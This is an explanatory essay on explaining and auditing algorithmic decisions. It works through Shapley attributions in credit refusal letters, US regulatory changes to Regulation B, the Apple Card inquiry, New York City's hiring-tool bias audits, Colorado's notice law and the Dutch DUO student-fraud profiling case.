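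The usual rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. SHAP, the feature attribution method, applies it to models. The lender starts with the average score of a reference group and puts in the applicant's own facts one at a time, noting how much the average moves at each step. Because the size of a step depends on the order, the lender repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average of its steps. In symbols, for n factors,

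φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of factors, v(S) is the group's average score with those factors fixed at the applicant's values, and the sum runs over every S that excludes factor i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

For example, an applicant might score 500 under a model based only on card use and income, when the average for all applicants is 600. If the lender replaces only everyone's card use with hers and runs the model again, the average falls to 540. If it replaces only their incomes, the average is 590. If it replaces both, everyone gets her score, so the average is 500.

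Card use lowers the score by 60 points (600 to 540) if it is entered first and by 90 (590 to 500) if it is entered after income, an average of 75. Income lowers the score by 10 points if it is entered first and by 40 if it is entered second, an average of 25. Together the two averages account for the 100-point gap between her score and the average applicant's, and card use is the main reason for it.

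The lender could equally have compared her with applicants who just passed. Their average is 560, and the same steps give different results:

| | All applicants | Applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Group's average score | 600 | 560 |
| With her card use | 540 | 530 |
| With her income | 590 | 510 |
| With both | 500 | 500 |
| Card use: put in first, second | −60, −90 | −30, −10 |
| **Shapley value of card use** | **−75** | **−20** |
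| Income: put in first, second | −10, −40 | −50, −30 |
| **Shapley value of income** | **−25** | **−40** |

Income is now the main reason, even though the model, the applicant and her score haven't changed. One plausible explanation is that many people who just pass also use their cards heavily but earn more than she does, so her income stands out among them but her card use doesn't.

For a plain scorecard, a factor's Shapley value equals the applicant's points minus the group's average points, which is the calculation in the commentary. A lender that replaces its scorecard with a neural network and uses Shapley values can therefore argue that it is still using the approved method, whichever reference group it chooses. Two lenders with identical models but different reference groups could send this woman letters with different first reasons, and both would have a good case that they had named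 the "principal" one. The commentary does not require them to tell her which group they compared her with.

In this example, the lender can avoid the problem by listing both factors. When there are 200 factors and room to list about four, the choice of group can determine which ones the applicant is told about. The lender also has some freedom to choose the group that produces the less embarrassing list, although it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

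Comparing the applicant with people who just passed can point her to the wrong factor, even though she wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan. Suppose the pass mark is 555. If she reduced her card use to that of an ordinary applicant and her income stayed the same, she would score 590 on average and pass. With an ordinary applicant's income and her present card use, she would score only 540. Reducing her card use would therefore help her more, but the comparison with people who just passed would have put income first. A Shapley value is a share of a gap in scores, and it does not measure how many points she would gain by changing something. For that she needs a counterfactual explanation, which Regulation B does not require.

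The calculation also grows rapidly with the number of factors. Two factors require four averages and 20 require more than a million, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample. Some of the hypothetical applicants it creates, such as a student with a surgeon's income, may be unlike anyone in the model's training data. Lenders that use other explanation methods may get yet another order of reasons.

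### Two circulars and their withdrawal

In May 2022, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even if its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving such reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation's accuracy, which "may not be possible" with less interpretable models. This was probably the most demanding sentence in the document, since an applicant can't tell whether the listed reasons accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

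Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusing credit, and some lenders might simply tick the closest one. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that they may not do so if the listed reasons don't accurately and specifically describe the real ones. BH Law PLLC's *CFPB Circular 2023-03* reports one of the CFPB's examples, in which a model turns down an applicant because of her profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. Given only that reason, she might look for a better-paid job in the same profession and be refused again.

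The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars and 65 other documents in May 2025 in its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It also complained that many of its guidance documents had gone beyond the law, but it did not single out these two. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The CFPB's web page for the 2023 circular now has only a note that the content has been archived.

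The duty existed before the circulars, which mostly quoted the regulation and its commentary, and withdrawing the circulars left both texts unchanged. A lender must still accurately describe the factors it scored, which it can't do without knowing what they were. The instruction to check post-hoc explanations for accuracy is harder to replace, because the commentary on these notices contains nothing so direct. A court could infer the same requirement from the word "accurately", but someone would first have to sue and show that the reasons in a letter were wrong, which is difficult without access to the model.

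### The Apple Card complaints

The duty to give reasons also has a gap, even when the model is simple. It covers only refusals and other adverse actions, so it leaves out someone who is approved for a credit card but given a disappointing limit.

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination and a "black box" algorithm. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

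The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the bank, investigated it for two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is intentionally using sex or another protected characteristic in a decision. *Disparate impact* occurs when a policy that is neutral on its face has unequal results for protected groups. To test for disparate impact, the department's examiners ran a regression analysis on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no unlawful discrimination of either kind.

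The department then asked the bank to explain its decisions about the individuals who had complained. The bank could do so every time, using factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared a bank account often had quite different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. So the algorithm was not a black box in the sense the entrepreneur meant, but the bank had not given these explanations to the customers.

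The department acknowledged that the law required reasons only for refusals, but criticised the bank for a lack of transparency that had caused confusion it could have reduced. The bank had also made new customers wait six months before they could ask for a higher limit. A refusal would have entitled a woman to reasons, but she could not make the request during those six months. The bank dropped the waiting period in the month of the complaints.

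In June 2020 Apple and the bank began inviting some refused applicants to join a programme called Path to Apple Card. It gave them specific steps, such as paying every loan on time or reducing their card debt, and promised them a card if they completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. These instructions are much closer to what the Senate wanted in 1976 than a letter reading "card use, income". The programme did not cover the people the bank had accepted, with whom the row had started. They got a web page describing the kinds of data the bank uses.

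The clearance was limited to a comparison of women with men who had similar credit characteristics. If wives tend to have thinner credit histories because the mortgage is in the husband's name, they can get lower limits without affecting that comparison. The department acknowledged more generally that credit scoring can comply with the law and still "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality". It also noted that almost all of the people who complained had good access to credit elsewhere, so their cases were a poor guide to who is denied credit.

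### The end of the federal effects test

Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has had no counterpart to the second half of New York's inquiry. From 1977 the regulation had referred to an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for disparate impact. A practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way. NCRC's *CFPB Final Rule Dismantles Disparate Impact Under ECOA*, a statement from a group that campaigns for fair lending, gives the example of a minimum loan size. A lender that refuses to write small mortgages applies the same rule to everyone, but it excludes more borrowers of colour, including creditworthy ones.

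The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test from the regulation, which now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". Lenders still may not design or apply neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging a group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

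The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B keeps the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), which is written for consumer lawyers and hostile to the rule, lists adverse action notices among the parts of the regulation left unchanged.

The CFPB's main argument is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows effects claims. It explained that a discrimination law allows them when its wording covers the results of people's actions as well as their motives, provided this fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such wording because it forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable. The CFPB finds nothing similar in the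 Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and points out that the Federal Reserve relied only on reports by congressional committees when it adopted the effects test.

It also had practical objections. To avoid liability, lenders might consider race or sex when designing their policies, which the Act is supposed to prevent. They might also give up cheaper or more innovative methods because they couldn't predict the effect on each group. Supporters of the rule added that lenders already have an incentive to lend to anyone who will repay.

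About 64,500 people and organisations commented on the proposal, and most opposed it. The National Association of Consumer Advocates argues in its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that "on the basis of" refers to effects. The National Consumer Law Center adds that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test. Critics also point out that the Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies "are free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and cited *Griggs* as a guide. Regulators then read the Act that way for almost 50 years, while Congress amended it several times without objecting.

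The CFPB seems to have the stronger argument on the wording alone, since "on the basis of" can easily mean "because of" and the Act has no phrase like the one in the Fair Housing Act. The critics have strong evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, and the CFPB does not really deny it, but argues that committee reports cannot supply what the text lacks. The outcome depends on how much weight a judge gives to the text and to Congress's intent. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges must interpret statutes themselves and need not defer to the agency. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, partly on this ground and partly because of how the CFPB made it.

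The change matters more for complex models than for older lending methods. A loan officer who uses postcodes to keep out black applicants discriminates intentionally, which is still illegal. A model can learn the same proxy from old repayment records without its developers knowing, a point several opponents of the rule made about artificial intelligence. An explanation could show that postcode was the main reason for a refusal, but under the CFPB's reading, this would establish a violation only if there were also proof that somebody intended to use postcode as a proxy for race.

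The CFPB acknowledged that some consumers may face reduced legal protections or greater barriers to credit, while others may benefit from lower prices or faster decisions, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The CFPB had no data to estimate the size of these effects.

### Where people can still bring an effects claim

The Fair Housing Act still allows effects claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, so a borrower could challenge the minimum loan size in NCRC's example. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but a repeal would not undo the Supreme Court's reading of the statute.

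Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists the lending that falls outside that Act, including credit cards, personal loans, most car loans and some small business credit. Applicants for these types of credit depend mainly on their state for protection. The National Consumer Law Center names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there, so it could still conduct both parts of its Apple Card inquiry. The older federal civil rights statutes do not help, because they require proof of intent.

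Mississippi is the only state with no credit discrimination statute. A woman refused a car loan there will still get a letter giving the reason, which may truthfully be "length of residence". If that factor excludes far more black applicants than white ones, she will have to prove that the lender intended this, or persuade a judge that the CFPB is wrong to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as requiring proof of intent.

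## Hiring audits in New York and adverse-decision notices in Colorado

American lenders must give refused applicants reasons, but they don't have to tell them how often they refuse women or black applicants. By contrast, New York City employers that screen people with certain automated tools have had to publish how often the tool selects members of each sex and ethnic group since July 2023, but they don't have to tell rejected applicants why the tool screened them out. Colorado's law doesn't require a bias audit, but from 1 January 2027 employers, lenders, landlords and others must write to people who lose out in a decision that software materially influenced.

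### The calculation New York requires

The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor works out two figures for each group:

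selection rate = people selected ÷ people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 400 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool picks 100 of the men and 36 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 25 per cent and 18 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 18/25, or 0.72. The auditor also calculates these figures for seven racial and ethnic groups and for the 14 combinations of those groups with sex.

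American employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.72 is below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.72 may keep using the tool.

Some tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them. The auditor then calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way. In the city's example, a tool scores people for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women (25%) and 12 of the 16 Hispanic men (75%) score above the median, so the women's ratio is 0.33.

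The median is a poor dividing line if the employer interviews only the top few scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, it would interview no women.

Ratios for small groups are also unstable. In a second example from the city, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as these women do, but must justify the omission and still publish the group's numbers. Even with 200 women, the ratio of 0.72 could be due to chance. A tool equally likely to select men and women would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 19. The rule does not require auditors to calculate this probability,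 though a reader with some knowledge of statistics could do so from the published counts.

### One ratio with two possible causes

The employer, the applicants and the city can see from the 0.72 that the tool picks women less often than men, but they can't see why.

Suppose the tool discards anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history and then picks a third of the rest. If 300 of the men and 108 of the women have no such gap, it picks 100 men and 36 women. Suppose a second employer is hiring lorry drivers from a pool of the same size, and its tool discards anyone without the right licence before picking a third of the rest. If 300 of the men and 108 of the women hold the licence, it also picks 100 men and 36 women, so the two employers would publish identical audits. A driver needs the licence, so the second employer could raise the ratio only by attracting or training more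 women who can drive lorries. An old career gap may have little to do with how well someone works, and the first employer could probably close the difference by dropping the criterion.

According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, an employer whose tool has a discriminatory effect can be liable unless it can show, among other things, that the tool is job-related. A claimant can use the impact ratio to start such a claim, but neither side can use it to argue whether the tool is job-related. The federal credit regulation no longer recognises claims based on discriminatory effect.

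A global explanation of the model would distinguish the career gap from the licence, but Local Law 144 doesn't require one. As Cen and Alur point out, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can comply by working from a spreadsheet of outcomes, without looking at the model. This makes the audit cheap, works as well for a neural network as for a scorecard, and exposes no trade secrets.

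At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants which qualifications and characteristics it assesses. If a tool rejects people with career gaps, the employer could truthfully list "employment history", but few applicants would guess that a gap would rule them out. The notice must also include instructions for requesting another selection process. The city's rule doesn't require the employer to provide one, although DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out".

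### The audits employers published

The city keeps no central list of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching company websites for them for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500.

In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. A single low ratio is weak evidence that a tool discriminates, because a full audit contains 23 ratios, and all but three, which are 1.00 by definition, could be low. In an earlier and smaller collection that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8. If each of the other 20 ratios had an independent 4 per cent chance of being low, 56 per cent of audits would contain at least one low ratio. This is only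 a rough check, because the ratios in one audit aren't independent.

High ratios are weak evidence too, because employers often don't know who their applicants are. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and several audits had more people missing than counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* people are missing, then the group's true selection rate lies between

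s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the example of the 400 men and 200 women, suppose that another 100 applicants left the question about sex blank. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 36/300, or 12 per cent, and their ratio 0.48. If it selected them all instead, the rate would be 45 per cent and the ratio 1.81, and the tool would heavily favour women. Across the published audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that these extremes are unlikely. When they assumed that the applicants with missing data had the same make-up as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

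An employer may also rely on an audit that pools its data with other employers'. Suppose ten employers have equal numbers of applicants. Nine select 25 per cent of both men and women, and the tenth selects 25 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women. The pooled rate for women is 23.5 per cent and the ratio is 0.94. The tenth employer, whose own ratio is 0.40, may post the 0.94 on its website. Readers of actual audits often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted them.

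The law allows test data when there is too little real data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so its ratios don't measure how the tool treats people.

Auditors did not always follow the formula either. In 54 per cent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the organisation's study with Cornell University and the institute Data & Society, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits and notices.

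### Few audits and fewer complaints

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt, and each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt. It has a motive to decide that it is, since a published ratio of 0.72 could help someone sue.

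In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that found the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker department had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting.

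The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and an employer that posted nothing was less likely to be checked than one that posted a bad audit.

The city otherwise waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received two. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline and found that 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer. Better call routing would help, but complaints are a poor way to enforce this law. A rejected woman has no way of knowing that the tool marked her or other women down for a career gap, so she is unlikely to complain to the city.

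The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look systematically for violations beyond complaints, or to investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 cases. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the most common auditors in the collection that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, so stricter enforcement would probably be good for its business.)

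The calculation seems not to have changed in 2026. The department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, but the proposed rules it describes concern hidden fees and chatbots. Employers caught breaking the hiring law face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

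### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's first attempt, in 2024, went much further than New York's. Senate Bill 24-205 would have required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to carry out regular impact assessments and state the principal reasons for any decision that went against someone.

The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 but never did. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. Accounts of what followed differ. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, while Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* says the attorney general promised not to enforce the law that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*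 (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI's suit was still pending in October, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that the suit could delay the new law too.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services if software played more than a trivial part in the outcome. Within 30 days of deciding against someone, the organisation must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. It must also tell them how to get more information, correct their data and ask for a human review.

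The statute does not list reasons among the things she must receive. If the woman with the career gap had applied for her job in Denver, this letter would arguably be enough:

"We have not selected you for interview. Screening software scored your application, and we invited the applicants with the highest scores."

On request, she could get the software's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of the data it used, such as "employment history, from your CV". Someone refused a loan in the same city would at least get reasons. An organisation in Colorado may withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it is withholding something, whereas D&B in Vienna had to let an authority or court decide whether it could withhold one.

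The human reviewer, unlike the applicant, must have access to the "principal factors" behind the software's output. The reviewer must also have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the output. These conditions are demanding, but the applicant still has to argue her case without knowing the factors. She would have to guess that a gap in her work history was the problem before she could explain that she had spent two years looking after a child. The organisation also has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 50,000 applicants may well say that reviewing its decisions would not be reasonable.

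Her right to correct her data is firmer, but it doesn't cover scores, predictions or opinions. If the software misread a date on her CV and wrongly found a gap in her employment, the employer must tell her how to get the error corrected.

The attorney general could still ask for more, because the statute requires him to adopt rules on the notices by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, and lets him set standards for describing the software's role. He published a draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed for the hearing, asks for reasons specific to each decision, so that people can identify what may be wrong with it. The privacy group EPIC also wants stronger rules. But Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft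 Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the draft already goes beyond the statute, and asks for at least another twelve months to comply.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and he must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before acting, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. New York's experience shows the risk of having an under-resourced agency wait for complaints, even under a law that covers only hiring and promotion.

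California's rules on automated decisions, which companies must also follow from 1 January 2027, come closer to requiring a real explanation. They let a person ask about the logic of the tool and how the company used its output in her case. But they apply to fewer systems because, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, the state's privacy law covers only certain businesses and the rules cover only software that replaces human judgment or comes close to it. Colorado's law can apply even when a person makes the decision and the software only ranks the candidates.

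### Whether letters could reveal discrimination

New York's audits and Colorado's notices address different problems. An audit can show that a tool rejects women more often than men, which no applicant can tell from her own file. But an applicant whose CV the software misread needs a letter, a correction and a second review, even if the tool's impact ratio is 1.00. These remedies also work when an employer doesn't know its applicants' race, which is the most common weakness of New York's audits.

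If enough people received letters, someone might piece the pattern together from them. To give this idea its best chance, suppose that Colorado did require reasons and that the employer stated them truthfully. The tool is the one that discards people with career gaps, and the applicants are the same 400 men and 200 women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Letter giving a career gap as the reason | 100 | 92 |
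| Letter giving another reason | 200 | 72 |
| Selected, so no letter | 100 | 36 |
| **All applicants** | **400** | **200** |

A woman who receives one of these letters learns that her career gap counted against her, which is more than she would learn in New York. She doesn't learn that 91 other women received the same explanation. A journalist who obtained all 192 letters about career gaps would find that more went to men than to women, and might conclude that there was no bias against women to report.

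The journalist would learn more if she had every rejection letter and knew the sex of each recipient. She would find that the gap is the reason given in 56 per cent of the women's letters and 33 per cent of the men's. That difference is a good lead but doesn't prove unequal selection. An employer that selected 50 of the 200 women, the same rate as for men, could have sent letters in the same proportions, with the gap given as the reason to 84 of the 150 rejected women.

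To settle the matter, she needs data on the people who got no letter. The last row of the table provides it, and she can then see that the career-gap criterion eliminated 46 per cent of the women and 25 per cent of the men, and that the tool picked a third of the remaining women and a third of the remaining men. She now has the ratio of 0.72 that would have been published in New York, and she knows that the career-gap criterion caused it and is the one the employer should have to defend or drop.

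Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to compile this table. Organisations must keep records for three years to show that they complied, and the statute's examples are version numbers, change logs and documentation. They don't have to record applicants' sex or race, count outcomes by group or send the letters to the state. The attorney general's annual reports to the legislature, which start in 2028, must cover the cases he has brought and the time he has allowed for corrections. State discrimination law still applies, and complying with the notice rules is not a defence, so a rejected applicant who sued could try to get the figures from the employer. But she would need some reason to suspect discrimination before suing, and a letter about her alone provides very little.

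Collecting reasons together with outcomes is feasible. For years, larger American mortgage lenders have reported the result of each application to the federal government, along with the reasons for any refusal and the applicant's race and sex. Dutch auditors have also been able to examine group statistics alongside a model they could read. A similar hiring law would combine New York's applicant counts with the principal factors that Colorado reserves for the reviewer. It would still need applicants willing to state their race and sex, and an agency with more than 0.4 of a full-time position to read the results.

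## Fraud checks on Dutch students and Amsterdam welfare applicants

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a simple points table to decide which students to suspect of fraud. The criteria were public and did not include ethnic origin. Yet DUO mostly checked students whose families came from outside Europe, and the government has since had to reverse about 10,000 penalties. Amsterdam later built a more sophisticated model to screen welfare applications. This model was also readable, and the city tested it for bias before using it. If discrimination becomes visible once a model is simple enough to read, people should have been able to see it in both systems.

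### DUO's points table

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is now €2,300 a year, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*, and some students claim it while secretly staying at home. DUO wanted to send inspectors to the likeliest cheats, so it scored every recipient on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, give the formula and the full table of points:

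risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on education and ranges from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students at the two lowest levels of vocational education. R₂ ranges from 5 to 120 points and is generally higher for students who are younger or live closer to their parents. R₃ adds as many as 30 points if official records disagree about a student's age. DUO treated a total of 60 or more as high risk.

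A 22-year-old at the lowest vocational level who lives 4 km from her parents and whose records agree has an R₂ of 65, so she scores 1.2 × 65 = 78, which is high risk. A university student of the same age, living at the same distance, scores 0.8 × 65 = 52, which is medium. If the vocational student lived 15 km away, she would score 36, which is low.

The score only put students on a list. DUO's staff reviewed the list and chose whom to check, an outside firm visited the student's address, and DUO then decided whether to reclaim the money and impose a fine.

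The table shows that DUO was more suspicious of vocational students, but it contains nothing about origin. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International objects both to the suspicion of vocational students and to the effect on racialised groups. DUO later commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. Its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found no sign that parliament, government auditors, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO that these criteria might be biased, although they had been public since 2012. DUO did look into discrimination in 2019, after a scandal over childcare benefits, but it apparently checked only whether the profile discriminated directly, which it did not.

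In a November 2024 letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*), the education minister admitted that the ministry and DUO had not done enough about earlier signs of unwanted effects.

### A rule that selects one group twice as often

An invented example shows why a readable rule can hide this kind of effect. An agency pays grants to 1,000 students in a town, 200 with a migration background and 800 without. It gives 60 points to anyone who lives within 5 km of their parents and 20 points to anyone in vocational education, and it checks everyone with at least 60 points. Of the 1,000 students, 300 live that close to their parents and 500 are in vocational education.

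A vocational student who lives 2 km from her parents scores 80. The average score is 28, with 18 points from distance (30 per cent of 60) and 10 from education (half of 20). A feature attribution such as SHAP divides the 52 points between her score and the average into +42 for distance and +10 for education. Both figures are exactly right, and origin has no figure because the rule doesn't use it.

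Now suppose that the agency applies the same rule in a second town, which has the same number of students in each group and the same totals for distance and education. The only difference is who lives near their parents:

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, with a migration background | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Checked, without one | 200 of 800 (25%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
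| Ratio of the two rates | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Attribution for a student with 80 points | Distance +42, education +10 | Distance +42, education +10 |

In the first town, the rule selects students with a migration background twice as often as other students, and in the second it treats the two groups alike. An auditor who had all 1,000 attributions from each town but did not know the students' origins could not tell which town had the problem.

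With the numbers for each group, she could tell immediately, but as with New York's audits, she would need the rule or an explanation of it to find the cause. She would see that vocational education alone never brings anyone to 60 points, so distance must be the cause. She still would not know whether the agency had a good reason to use distance, which depends on how often students who live near their parents cheat.

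A bias audit therefore has to detect a gap between groups, find its cause, and judge whether it is justified. Explanations help mostly with finding the cause. In DUO's case, investigators had the rule from the start but spent most of a year getting the numbers.

### Detecting the gap

Dutch journalists published the first numbers in June 2023, after asking 32 lawyers about the students they had defended against DUO, as Dutch News' *Students who faced discrimination by Duo to get compensation* recounts. Of 376 clients, 367 had a migration background. The minister immediately stopped the selection process, and DUO switched to checking students at random.

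Students who hire lawyers may not be typical of those DUO checked, and DUO kept no data on students' origin. The consultancy PwC, working for the ministry, therefore used migration statistics for each postcode. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked students in neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background more often than the profile would justify. Based on this evidence, the minister apologised in March 2024 for *indirect discrimination*, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

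In May 2024 the national statistics office, Statistics Netherlands, linked DUO's records to its own data on where students and their parents were born. It gave Algorithm Audit no names, only the make-up of 1,401 groups of students, with numbers rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students through each stage for 2014, the last year in which all types of student could get the grant:

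| Stage, 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected by staff and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visited, grant found to be correct | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visited, grant found to be wrongly claimed | 1,240 | 86.3% |

The profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff selected them for a check 6.2 times as often, and these students were 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. These ratios work like New York's impact ratio, except that being selected here is a disadvantage.

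A single ratio can, however, hide differences within a group. For 2019 the Dutch-born children of non-European migrants were about as over-represented among high scores as in 2014, even though the profile's ratio for all students with a non-European background was 0.9, apparently slightly in their favour. The group's average was lower because the profile gave no points to students whose parents' address was unknown, many of whom were refugees and other immigrants. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often.

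### Finding the cause

Because the profile was simple, Algorithm Audit could compare each criterion with students' origin. In 2014, 63 per cent of students at the two lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13 per cent at university. The share was over 40 per cent among students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11 per cent among those living more than 50 km away. Education level and distance from parents were therefore proxies for a non-European background, and they raised the scores of students with that background.

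Age had the opposite effect, because the profile gave older students fewer points and students over 25 were much more likely to have a non-European background. If DUO had dropped age to make the profile fairer, it would probably have widened the gap.

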